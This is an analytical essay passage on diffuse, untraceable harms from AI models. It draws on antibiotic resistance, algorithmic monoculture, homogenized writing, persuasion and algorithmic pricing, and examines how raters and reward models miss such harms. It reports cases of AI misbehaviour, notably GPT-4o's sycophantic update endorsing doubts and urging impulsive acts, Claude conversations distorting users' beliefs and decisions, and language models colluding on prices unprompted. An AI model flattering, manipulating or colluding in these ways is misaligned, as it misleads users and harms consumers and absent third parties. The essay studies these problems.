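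More recent evidence is just as mixed. Hernandez-Santiago, Davey and colleagues observe in *Changes in resistance among coliform bacteraemia* (2019) that campaigns for more careful prescribing can change what doctors do, but that there is less evidence of a fall in resistant infections. Qazinform's *Patients still at risk as antibiotic resistance plans fall short* mentions 21,129 resistant bloodstream infections in England in 2025, despite declining antibiotic use in the health service. There might, however, have been more infections without that decline.

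### Whether a lost trail stays lost

When Allen asked his question in 2003, a claim like Lliuya's would have had little science behind it. The atmosphere is still as complex as it was then, but researchers now have longer records, faster computers and an agreed way of posing the question. They can estimate, as a percentage, how much climate change contributed to damage that nobody could attribute in 2003.

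Attribution has improved for resistance too. In 2011 a resistant strain of the bacterium *Klebsiella* spread through the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, infecting or colonising 18 patients, six of whom died of the infection. Snitkin and colleagues (2012) compared the complete genetic sequences of the samples and traced the outbreak to a single patient, a link that older laboratory methods could not have shown. The patient had gone home three weeks before the next case appeared.

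The sequences could not show whose prescriptions had favoured the strain before that patient caught it. Better records and more samples might fill in some of that history, but they would not help with Ben, who caught a stranger's resistant strain because he had not already caught Anna's. Tracing his infection to Anna's pills would require knowing which bacteria she would have passed to him if she had skipped them. That infection never happened, so there is no sample to sequence.

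So a claim that a harm will "never" be attributable needs an argument about that particular harm. The claim is weak if the harm is unattributable only in practice, as with untested infections in most countries. It is much stronger if the harm comes from something that didn't happen, like the phone call the brother didn't make to his sister. Even with a complete log of his conversations with the assistant, a reader could not tell whether he would otherwise have called her.

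### What carries over to AI models

The use of AI models has no common unit of measurement like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Companies can count users, conversations or words, but an hour of help with a spreadsheet isn't interchangeable with an hour of flattery about a family quarrel, just as penicillin isn't interchangeable with carbapenems. Nobody could calculate that one firm is responsible for 0.38% of a fall in apologies, so a proportional claim like Lliuya's would have no percentage to rely on.

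Without a common unit, it is hard to divide up the blame, but the total harm may still be measurable. The GRAM researchers estimated deaths from resistance using data on infections and deaths, so they didn't need to convert prescriptions into a common unit. For AI, the same approach would mean measuring outcomes such as loneliness or the diversity of ideas, and comparing people or places with different exposure to AI.

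Diffuse harms from AI models should in some respects be easier to study than antibiotic resistance was. A fairly small number of companies run the most widely used models, and they can keep records of every answer, whereas the prescriptions behind a resistant strain may be scattered over decades and continents. A company can also give a new version of a model to some towns and not others, much as the trial in Niger did with azithromycin, but no comparable trial is possible for global warming.

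But researchers studying AI may lose their comparison group. The placebo villages in Niger remained useful for comparison because resistance did not noticeably spread to them in two years. An AI model can influence non-users through what users write and say, and if nearly everyone comes to use similar assistants, few unexposed towns will remain. Researchers who want a baseline would have to measure it early.

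A company can withdraw an AI model in a day, but nobody can remove emitted carbon dioxide from the atmosphere that quickly. The habits people formed while using the model may outlast it, as may the text it generated, some of which will end up in the training data of later models. Those effects might fade within months, like antibiotic resistance in a treated patient, or persist, like resistance to sulphonamides after doctors had almost stopped prescribing them.

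## Population-wide effects of AI models that have been measured

Researchers can measure a loss of diversity without a common unit of AI use. They compare the collected writing of a group of people who used an AI model with that of a similar group who did not. These comparisons are the most direct evidence so far of an effect on a whole population that none of its members bears individually.

### How a group can lose while every writer gains

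Nguyen and colleagues measure diversity by the average dissimilarity of pairs of works. If a share x of writers use the same model, the diversity of the whole collection is

D(x) = (1 − x)² × D_H + x² × D_A + 2x(1 − x) × D_HA

where D_H is the average dissimilarity of two unaided works, D_A that of two assisted works, and D_HA that of an unaided work and an assisted one. Average quality is Q(x) = (1 − x) × Q_H + x × Q_A.

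Suppose that unaided stories score 50 out of 100 for quality and assisted stories score 60, and that D_H is 0.60, D_A is 0.40 and D_HA is 0.55.

| Share of writers using the model | Average quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0.600 |
| 25% | 52.5 | 0.569 |
| 50% | 55 | 0.525 |
| 75% | 57.5 | 0.469 |
| 100% | 60 | 0.400 |

Each writer who switches to the model gains ten points, no matter how many others have switched. The first quarter of writers to switch lowered the group's diversity by 0.031, and the last quarter lowered it by 0.069, more than twice as much. In a population of 1,000, one writer's switch never lowers diversity by more than about 0.0003, so no one has much reason not to switch.

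Adoption doesn't always reduce diversity, though. If assisted stories were very unlike unaided ones, with D_HA at 0.75, diversity would be 0.625 when half the writers used the model. This is higher than if nobody used it, because an unusual style adds variety while it is still rare. If everyone used the model, diversity would fall to 0.40 as before.

### Experiments on writers

Much of this research follows *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), an experiment in which some writers received story ideas from a language model and others worked alone. Readers found the assisted stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers improved most. But the assisted stories were more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, in which everyone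 does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the work the model does. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which a human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. GPT-4 wrote its essays entirely by itself, so the figures are weak evidence about people who use a model for help.

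Nguyen and colleagues compared 11 arrangements for dividing work between people and AI, such as having the participant finish the model's draft or the model finish the participant's. For both stories and hypotheses, they set four tasks and collected about 50 answers to each task under each arrangement. When the model supplied only ideas and people wrote the answers, the hypotheses were more diverse than those written without AI, and the stories were slightly less diverse. Using five different models and a range of invented personas, instead of a single model, raised diversity in most arrangements.

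The researchers calculated the effect of adoption by mixing answers from separate groups, but people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. So they ran another study in which participants could decline the model's help. Half accepted a finished answer that they could copy, and the group's answers were 16% less diverse than those of people working alone. The mixing method had predicted a fall of 17%. It was less accurate on quality, which rose by 24% instead of the predicted 31%.

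Other experiments give conflicting evidence about which stage of the work people should do themselves. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), native and non-native English speakers invented metaphors. Their metaphors became more alike when a model suggested the ideas, but showed no detectable loss of variety when it only helped explain a metaphor they had already thought of. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided story writing into planning, writing, reviewing and revising. When a person planned the stories and AI did the rest, the stories were more varied than those made entirely by AI and just as creative.

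Both results suggest that people should supply the ideas, but Nguyen and colleagues found that AI ideas did little damage if people did the writing. The difference may be due to the tasks. A metaphor is little more than an idea, so someone who accepts a suggested metaphor has copied most of the work, while someone who accepts a story idea still has to write the story. Dong and Yakura also found that the model's help with explanations made the finished answers more alike when they compared metaphors and explanations together. Answers seem to become more alike in whichever part the model does.

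Individual writers have little incentive to do what is best for the group. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, metaphors based on AI ideas received higher creativity ratings than metaphors people produced alone.

These experiments have so far measured a loss of diversity, but none has shown that it harmed anyone. A reader who enjoys a story loses nothing if a stranger has read a similar one. Variety matters more when a group needs someone to think of an unusual idea. Suppose 2% of doctors would suggest the correct explanation of a puzzling illness unaided. The chance that at least one of 100 doctors suggests it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If they all consult the same assistant and only 0.1% now suggest it, the chance falls to about 10%. Patients would then suffer from the loss of diversity, even if the average suggestion had improved.

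### Scientists who use AI

Science is one field where a narrower range of ideas could do real damage. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, using a language model to identify those that relied on AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

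The researchers measured breadth by placing papers on a kind of map, with similar papers close together, and comparing the area covered by equal-sized batches. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less area than batches of other papers, and the gap appeared in all six sciences. AI papers tended to cluster on topics with plentiful data.

Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies, which goes further than their evidence. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total. In the formula above, pairs of AI papers make up about 0.006% of all pairs and mixed pairs about 1.5%, so science as a whole can hardly have narrowed yet. The finding is better read as a warning about what might happen if most scientists worked this way. Most of the AI papers used older kinds of machine learning, not language models. Ambitious scientists may also be quicker to take up new tools.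 The researchers compared people with similar early careers to allow for this, but such comparisons are less reliable than random assignment.

There is some evidence that AI can preserve a variety of methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two AI coding agents study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of researchers had already studied with the same data. Over 20 runs each, OpenAI's Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Anthropic's Claude Code ran nearly three times as many analyses as Codex. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. However, when the researchers told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs declaring it supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates barely changed. The study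 covers only one question and one dataset, but it suggests that varied analyses can still lead to the same wrong conclusion.

### When institutions share the same mistakes

Convergence can also affect people who never use an AI model. Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a creditworthy applicant who tries all three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If the banks use the same model, the chance is 1 in 10. Among 100,000 such applicants, the number rejected everywhere rises from 100 to 10,000. Auditing each bank separately would not reveal this change, because no bank has become less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore proposes judging a set of models by how often they all fail together, as well as by how often each one fails.

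Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, named the problem by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop and lose it to the same disease. They showed that firms can each make better decisions by adopting a more accurate algorithm and still hire worse people overall, because a second firm no longer independently assesses the candidates the first one passed over. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person?*, measured the effect by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the systems' mistakes were independent. If 2% of the applicants in the example failed at all three banks, the ratio would be 2% divided by 0.1%, or 20. The researchers found that training systems on the same data made them more likely to fail the same people.

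Different companies' models may also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), models from ten developers each chose between pairs of invented job applicants in 76 occupations. Before the developers trained the models to follow instructions and be helpful, 5.6% of applicants were rejected by every model. After this training, 17.3% were, and the share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups. The training also made most of the models slightly less likely to pick older applicants.

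Much of the extra agreement was reasonable, since the trained models were better at recognising which applicant had the more suitable skills. Each model had to choose one of the two, so training did not change the number of winners, and more applicants must have been chosen by nearly every model. The age bias is better evidence of harm, because the researchers changed only the graduation date. If real employers used these models in the same way, somebody could identify a victim by resubmitting an older applicant's CV with a later graduation date. Shared mistakes in hiring would then be hidden but traceable, at least for applicants whose result changed.

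Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that with 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be unemployed whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. If the firms share an algorithm, an applicant ranked second at one may be ranked first at the next, once the top applicant has been hired. Someone can also be ranked second by every firm and still not get a job when the firms use different algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan think the loss of information is a better objection, because several independent judgments are usually more reliable than one, but a single system that combined many algorithms could avoid that loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyzes one kind of hiring market mathematically and likewise concludes that monoculture there poses no grave risk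 to overall welfare.

This defence works well for jobs, whose number is roughly fixed, but less well for loans. A bank that wrongly rejects a good borrower does not have to lend the money to someone else, so shared mistakes can reduce the number of people who get loans.

Forecasts are easier to check than hiring decisions because their outcomes eventually become known. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from three companies to answer 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts whose errors have correlation r leaves (1 + 2r)/3 of a single forecast's error variance. Averaging therefore removes two thirds of the variance when errors are independent but only about 15% when r is 0.77, so consulting a second and third model adds little.

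The correlation of 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is one or zero. Two forecasters who answered roughly 50% to every question, with small independent random variations, would be wrong in the same direction every time, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that comparison is fair only if the earlier researchers used similar questions and the same measure.

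Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but only about as much as expected from people learning more about the right answer. After accounting for this, the estimated influence was 2.3% of the distance between the human and model forecasts, with a confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. A study this small had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

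### Whether widespread use makes the models worse

In the studies so far, the model stays the same however many people use it. But developers train new models partly on internet text, which now includes a great deal of AI output. When successive models are trained on the output of their predecessors, they can lose the rarer kinds of human writing and become less accurate, a process known as model collapse.

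*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) is a theoretical paper that analyses this as a game and does not measure any real population. People work in pairs, and each can do their share by hand, delegate it to AI, or do nothing. Work by hand costs the worker c_h and brings a benefit of b/2 to each partner. AI work costs less, c_a, and brings a/2 to each, where a = b − m × x, x is the share of people using AI, and m is how quickly the models deteriorate as use spreads. People gradually imitate whoever is doing best.

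In one of their examples, b is 4.5, c_h is 2 and c_a is 1.5. Without AI, everybody works by hand and gets 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. If AI is available and m is 2, the first users save half a unit of effort and their work is almost as good, so others copy them. The switching stops when half the population uses AI. By then a has fallen to 3.5, and the loss of quality exactly cancels the user's saving in effort. Everybody now gets 2.25, 10% less than without AI.

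People who still work by hand lose because their own efforts benefit them as much as before, but half of their partners now do poorer work. AI users lose too, because if they did better than people who work by hand, more people would switch to AI. The researchers prove that everyone loses whenever people would have done the task without AI and some of them still do it by hand.

Other assumptions give better results. If m is only 0.4, everyone switches to AI and ends up with 2.6, a small gain. AI also helps with tasks that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing routine meetings, even if the models deteriorate. But Baumann and colleagues warn that people who get used to AI for such tasks may also start using it where it does damage.

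Models have so far improved while their output has spread across the internet, which weakens the game's assumption that they get worse as more people use them. Developers can filter their training data and keep older human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models did not collapse when AI text was added to human text instead of replacing it. The game shows how sensible individual choices could make everyone worse off, but it is not evidence that they have done so.

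### Small changes of opinion

If an AI model shifts each person's views slightly, the total effect might be large even though hardly anyone notices. People often estimate the total by multiplying the average effect in an experiment by the number of users. This is correct only if the experiment's average also holds for those users, influencing one person doesn't change the effect on another, and the individual effects can be added up.

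Political persuasion does not fit these conditions well. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a model that argued for one of the candidates. People leaning towards Donald Trump moved about 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after talking to a model that supported her. People leaning towards Harris moved about 1.5 points towards Trump after talking to a model that supported him. The shift towards Harris was several times larger than the effects researchers had measured for political advertisements, but moving from 10 to 14 on such a scale wouldn't change anyone's vote.

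Suppose, to use invented figures, that a country has ten million voters, that only 5% of them discuss the election with a partisan model, and that 2% of those change their vote as a result. That would be 10,000 changed votes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, about 4,000 changed votes would remain, though a rival campaign with its own model might cancel most of them. Four thousand votes could decide a close election, and nobody could identify the voters who had been persuaded.

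Persuasion isn't necessarily harmful, since people sometimes change their minds after hearing a good argument. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Someone persuaded by a false claim is worse off in at least one respect, whether or not they vote differently.

An assistant that nobody thinks of as political could have a more diffuse influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. It affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey, and most of them didn't notice its bias. If millions of people used an assistant with the same slant, there would be no rival campaign to offset its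 influence. But the participants wrote only one short text, many of them probably had no strong views on the subject, and the survey came soon after they wrote.

### Slightly higher prices

Multiplying the average harm by the number of people affected works better for prices, because different people's losses in euros can be added together. Pricing programs are often much simpler than language models, but they have been in use longer, and researchers can study their effects in real markets.

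*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The researchers had no list of the stations that bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station adjusted its prices. Stations that seemed to have adopted the software increased their profit margins by about 9% on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. This suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other, since software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations with no competitors.

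If the usual margin is 8 cents a litre, a 9% increase in the margin adds about 0.7 cents. A driver who buys 1,000 litres a year pays roughly €7 more, and ten million such drivers pay about €70 million more. Their receipts don't show what the petrol would have cost without the software. The total is right only if the average increase applies to all ten million drivers and they buy as much petrol as before. It would be too low if stations without the software also raised their prices. Most of the money goes to station owners, so drivers lose more than society as a whole does.

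Many large American landlords use software that recommends rents, in some cases drawing on their competitors' private data. Estimates of the total cost to tenants depend heavily on the estimated increase per home. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim) estimated that coordination through such software added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024) estimated $70 a month, or $3.8 billion for all affected tenants in 2023, which implies about 4.5 million homes. At $25 a month, the total for the same number of homes would be less than $1.4 billion.

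The findings on prices come closest in this section to showing actual harm. Researchers observed real markets instead of asking people about their intentions, and found that people paid more for the same petrol or the same flat. Language models may also be able to raise prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices in a simulated market, and the prices rose above the competitive level although nobody had told the models to cooperate.

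### Whether small effects accumulate

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety researchers pay too much attention to dramatic events and too little to harm that builds up through everyday use. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read it alone would approve it. Over many sessions, though, the assistant learns which explanations the user likes and keeps supplying them, until the user finds it hard to consider any others.

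Li, Jiang and Liu argue that such harms are neglected partly because they are hard to attribute. A user who becomes isolated may have turned to the assistant because they were already lonely, and conversation logs, including those that Anthropic searched for signs of disempowerment, don't record what else was happening in the user's life. They present their case as a reason to investigate and say that it doesn't prove that repeated use is harmful.

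In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived brings it down. She argues that adding up the separate harms would underestimate the danger, because each makes the others worse. This is a coherent possibility, but it depends on how the harms interact, which researchers have barely begun to measure.

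Small effects can also fade or cancel out. Most of the writing experiments lasted less than 15 minutes, and a person who accepts an AI idea from a stranger's website may be more careful with their own novel. But Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which people's writing remained more alike after they stopped using AI. Researchers would need to follow the same people for longer to tell whether the effects fade or accumulate.

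A small average effect can also hide large harm to a few people. If a population's average score on some measure of well-being falls by one point, everybody may have lost one point, or 1% of people may have lost 100. The second case isn't a diffuse harm, because those people could be found and helped. Li, Jiang and Liu cite research in which social media use was associated with better moods for some teenagers, worse moods for others, and no change for the rest.

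The benefits of AI are often just as diffuse as the harms. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence on employment, reports productivity gains of 15–30% in field experiments. If some of that gain reaches customers as slightly lower prices, they will be no more able to trace it than drivers can trace an extra 0.7 cents on a litre of petrol. The evidence on jobs is mixed. American companies that adopted AI hired 13% fewer of their youngest workers, while in Denmark the economic effects were smaller than 1%. Anyone who adds up untraceable losses across a population also has to add up the untraceable gains, which will often go to different people.

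## Letting someone else judge on the victims' behalf

Adding up untraceable losses and gains takes data on whole populations, which AI developers seldom have when they decide how a model should behave. They usually collect judgments of individual answers instead. If the person judging isn't the one who would suffer, the developer is relying on the proxy fix, in which a stand-in's judgment replaces the complaint the victim can't make.

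### The stand-ins in use

The most common stand-in for the victims is the reader who clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Readers know better than anyone whether they liked an answer, but they can only guess how it will affect people who never see it, or themselves a year later. Developers also pay raters to compare two answers to someone else's question.

Raters are slow and expensive, so developers use their choices to train a reward model (also called a preference model), which can score millions of answers that no person reads. In the usual method, each answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

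1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the chance that a rater chooses A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the raters' choices. Each score depends on one question and one answer, not on what the assistant tells anyone else.

Simulated users are language models that play a person talking to an assistant. Appointed representatives, such as a patients' advocate or a panel of citizens, speak for people who are absent. A substitute measure is an easily collected number used in place of an outcome that is hard to measure, such as how often users return to an assistant as a sign of whether it is good for them.

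### The argument against them

The case against all these stand-ins has four steps:

1. A stand-in judges the item it is shown, usually one answer.
2. A diffuse harm either depends on how many other items share the same tendency or is too small to see in one item.
3. So the verdict on the item leaves the harm out.
4. Adding up verdicts that all leave out the same harm does not put it back.

Suppose 1,000 farmers in a district each ask an assistant which potato to plant. A field of white potatoes yields 100 sacks and a field of red ones 101. But red potatoes spread blight, and each red field reduces every farm's yield in the district by 0.003 sacks. Each farmer's question goes to a different rater, who compares an answer recommending red with one recommending white.

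| Red fields | Harvest on a white farm | Harvest on a red farm | Whole district |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100,000 |
| 500 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 99,000 |
| 1,000 | – | 98 | 98,000 |

A farmer who switches to red gains 0.997 sacks, whatever the neighbours do. All 1,000 raters therefore choose red, and each is right about which answer is better for that farmer. But together they have picked the policy that loses the district 2,000 sacks. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, since they already agree, and a reward model trained on their choices would repeat the mistake with high confidence.

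The argument is weaker when a harm is merely too small to see. Suppose an answer has a flaw so slight that raters choose it 49% of the time instead of 50%. Over 40,000 comparisons, that gap is four times the standard error, so a reward model could learn to avoid the flaw even if no rater consciously noticed it. This works only if the flaw affects people's choices and nothing attractive comes with it. It wouldn't work for flattery, because readers enjoy being flattered.

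Judging answers one at a time can also work if somebody already knows how large the omitted harm is. Each red field leaves the district three sacks worse off in total, so a developer could subtract three from the score of every answer that recommends red. A fixed penalty would not work for the loss of diversity among writers, because the damage done by one more user depends on how many there already are.

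### What 1.5 million conversations showed

The search of Claude conversations mentioned at the beginning is the largest test so far of whether users' approval tracks their interests. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, took the conversations from a single week, 12 to 19 December 2025, and studied patterns in them without reading people's chats. A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

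- **Reality distortion:** the assistant may leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming that the government is spying on them.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user lets the assistant decide what is right, or whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the assistant takes over personal decisions, for instance by writing romantic messages word for word and saying how many hours to wait before sending them.

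Sharma and colleagues call these "disempowerment potential", because one can rarely tell from a transcript what the user really values or did next. Severe cases were rare. The rate was one conversation in 1,300 for reality distortion, as mentioned above, and Anthropic's summary of the study gives about one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at one in 50 to one in 70 on each scale. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% reached at least the moderate level on some scale. If the one-in-1,300 rate applied to an assistant with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion.

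These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the automated ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels.

The researchers examined over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, the ratings alone gave no reason to suspect a problem.

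Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which answers the preference model scored highest. If half the answers to a prompt were disempowering, the chance that all 32 were would be about one in four billion, so there would nearly always have been a better answer to choose. But picking the highest-scoring answer did not much change how often answers were disempowering. The program that graded the answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a weak preference in either direction.

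Some users later changed their minds. About one conversation in 5,600 contained signs that someone had acted against their own values, usually by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. A typical reaction was "I should have listened to my own intuition." Rated conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments received below-average ratings. Users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs gave above-average ratings, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

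This harm can therefore be traced, at least in part, to particular messages and people. Someone who regrets a message knows what it said, who received it and who wrote it. Claude Opus 4.5, which did all the rating on users' behalf, also found the harm by reading one conversation at a time. It found what thumbs-up ratings did not show because users indicated whether they liked the conversation, while Opus assessed whether the assistant had taken over their judgment. To find harms like these, a developer may only need to ask a better question.

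But Opus had access only to the user's side. Reality distortion was most often about what another person thought or felt, and most of the people Claude called narcissists will never know about it. Mild cases are also closer to diffuse harm than severe ones. A user whose mistaken statistic goes uncorrected is unlikely to come back to express regret.

### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how several stand-ins for users approved the update.

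OpenAI trains its models with a mixture of reward signals, which cover things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

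The finished model did well in automated tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of people, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

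The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

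The episode proves that ratings can favour a change for the worse, but it is weaker evidence that stand-ins must miss such a change. A test for sycophancy was possible, and OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding one. The expert testers, who had spent a long time with the model, sensed a problem that they couldn't trace to any one answer. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over such concerns even when the A/B results look good.

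The flattery was also heavy enough for ordinary users to notice. An update that made ChatGPT only 2% more agreeable would probably have passed the same checks without producing any ridiculous examples for users to post online.

### Two ways a substitute measure fails

Medicine has a longer record of judging by substitute measures, and some of its failures killed patients. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and leaves the patient with extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors worried about these beats because they can turn into a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Judging a drug by whether it suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed sensible.

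The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this assumption. Doctors randomly assigned 755 heart attack patients to one of two drugs, flecainide or encainide, and 743 to a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs and 26 on the placebo had died. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, but they also caused fatal rhythm disturbances.

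At the placebo group's death rate, about 26 of the patients on the drugs would have died, so there were about 37 excess deaths. A doctor treating any one of these patients would have seen a better heart trace and then, perhaps, a death of a kind common among heart attack patients anyway. Only comparison with the placebo group showed that the better trace was misleading.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns that doctors later applied the CAST result to heart conditions the trial never covered. It would be just as hasty to conclude from CAST that substitute measures never work. They fail in this way when a treatment improves the measure through one mechanism and worsens the outcome through another.

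A measure can also be wrong from the start for some of the people it covers. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that cost as a measure of how ill the patient was. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care.

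If two patients are equally ill but one will receive $10,000 of care and the other $6,000, a program that ranks patients by predicted spending will rate the second as healthier, even if it predicts both sums perfectly. Obermeyer and colleagues found this error by comparing patients with the same score and finding that signs of uncontrolled illness were more common among the Black patients. Removing the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could identify the victims by re-ranking its patients by illness and seeing whom it had passed over, so they were hidden rather than diffuse.

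Thumbs-up ratings can fail in both ways. Flattery raises the rating without helping the reader, much as flecainide improved the heart trace. Only people who use the assistant give ratings, so the sister's loss is missing from the data, like care that a patient needed and never got. Telling raters to be more careful would not fix either problem.

### Pooling individual reports

Many people who each know very little may together know enough to reveal a harm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent system through which anyone affected by a particular AI model could report a bad experience. An administrator, such as the developer, a hospital that uses the model or an outside body, would combine the reports over time and act once they formed a worrying pattern.

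Their model is VAERS, the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Its staff look for problems that people report more often than expected from their normal frequency. When doctors began to see inflamed hearts after Covid-19 vaccination, they couldn't tell from their own patients how widespread the problem was. Later analysis of the pooled reports helped show that the extra risk was confined to younger men.

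Suppose a million people receive a vaccine and 20 of them would normally develop a certain illness in the following month. If 60 do and all of them report it, the excess is obvious. If only half report it, 30 reports still stand out against the expected 20. If only a quarter do, there are 15 reports, and the vaccine looks harmless. Publicity can produce the opposite error by encouraging people to report even minor aches.

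Pooling reports solves the problem of tracing a harm to its source, because a patient can report an inflamed heart without knowing whether the vaccine caused it. But the patient must still notice being ill, so the method does little for victims who don't know they have been harmed. Dai and colleagues would also let users' friends and relatives report, which is an improvement on the thumbs-up button. The sister could then file a report, but she would have to know that her brother had consulted an assistant and consider a call he didn't make worth reporting.

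Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reports are one-sided and open to manipulation, and that people may not bother to send them. They think OpenAI acted quickly on GPT-4o partly because complaints spread on Twitter, where likes and reposts gave a crude count of them. Accounts of users who developed spiritual delusions appeared on Reddit at about the same time, but by June 2025 the company had published no comparable response. That problem was also harder to fix than the GPT-4o one, which OpenAI addressed by restoring an old version.

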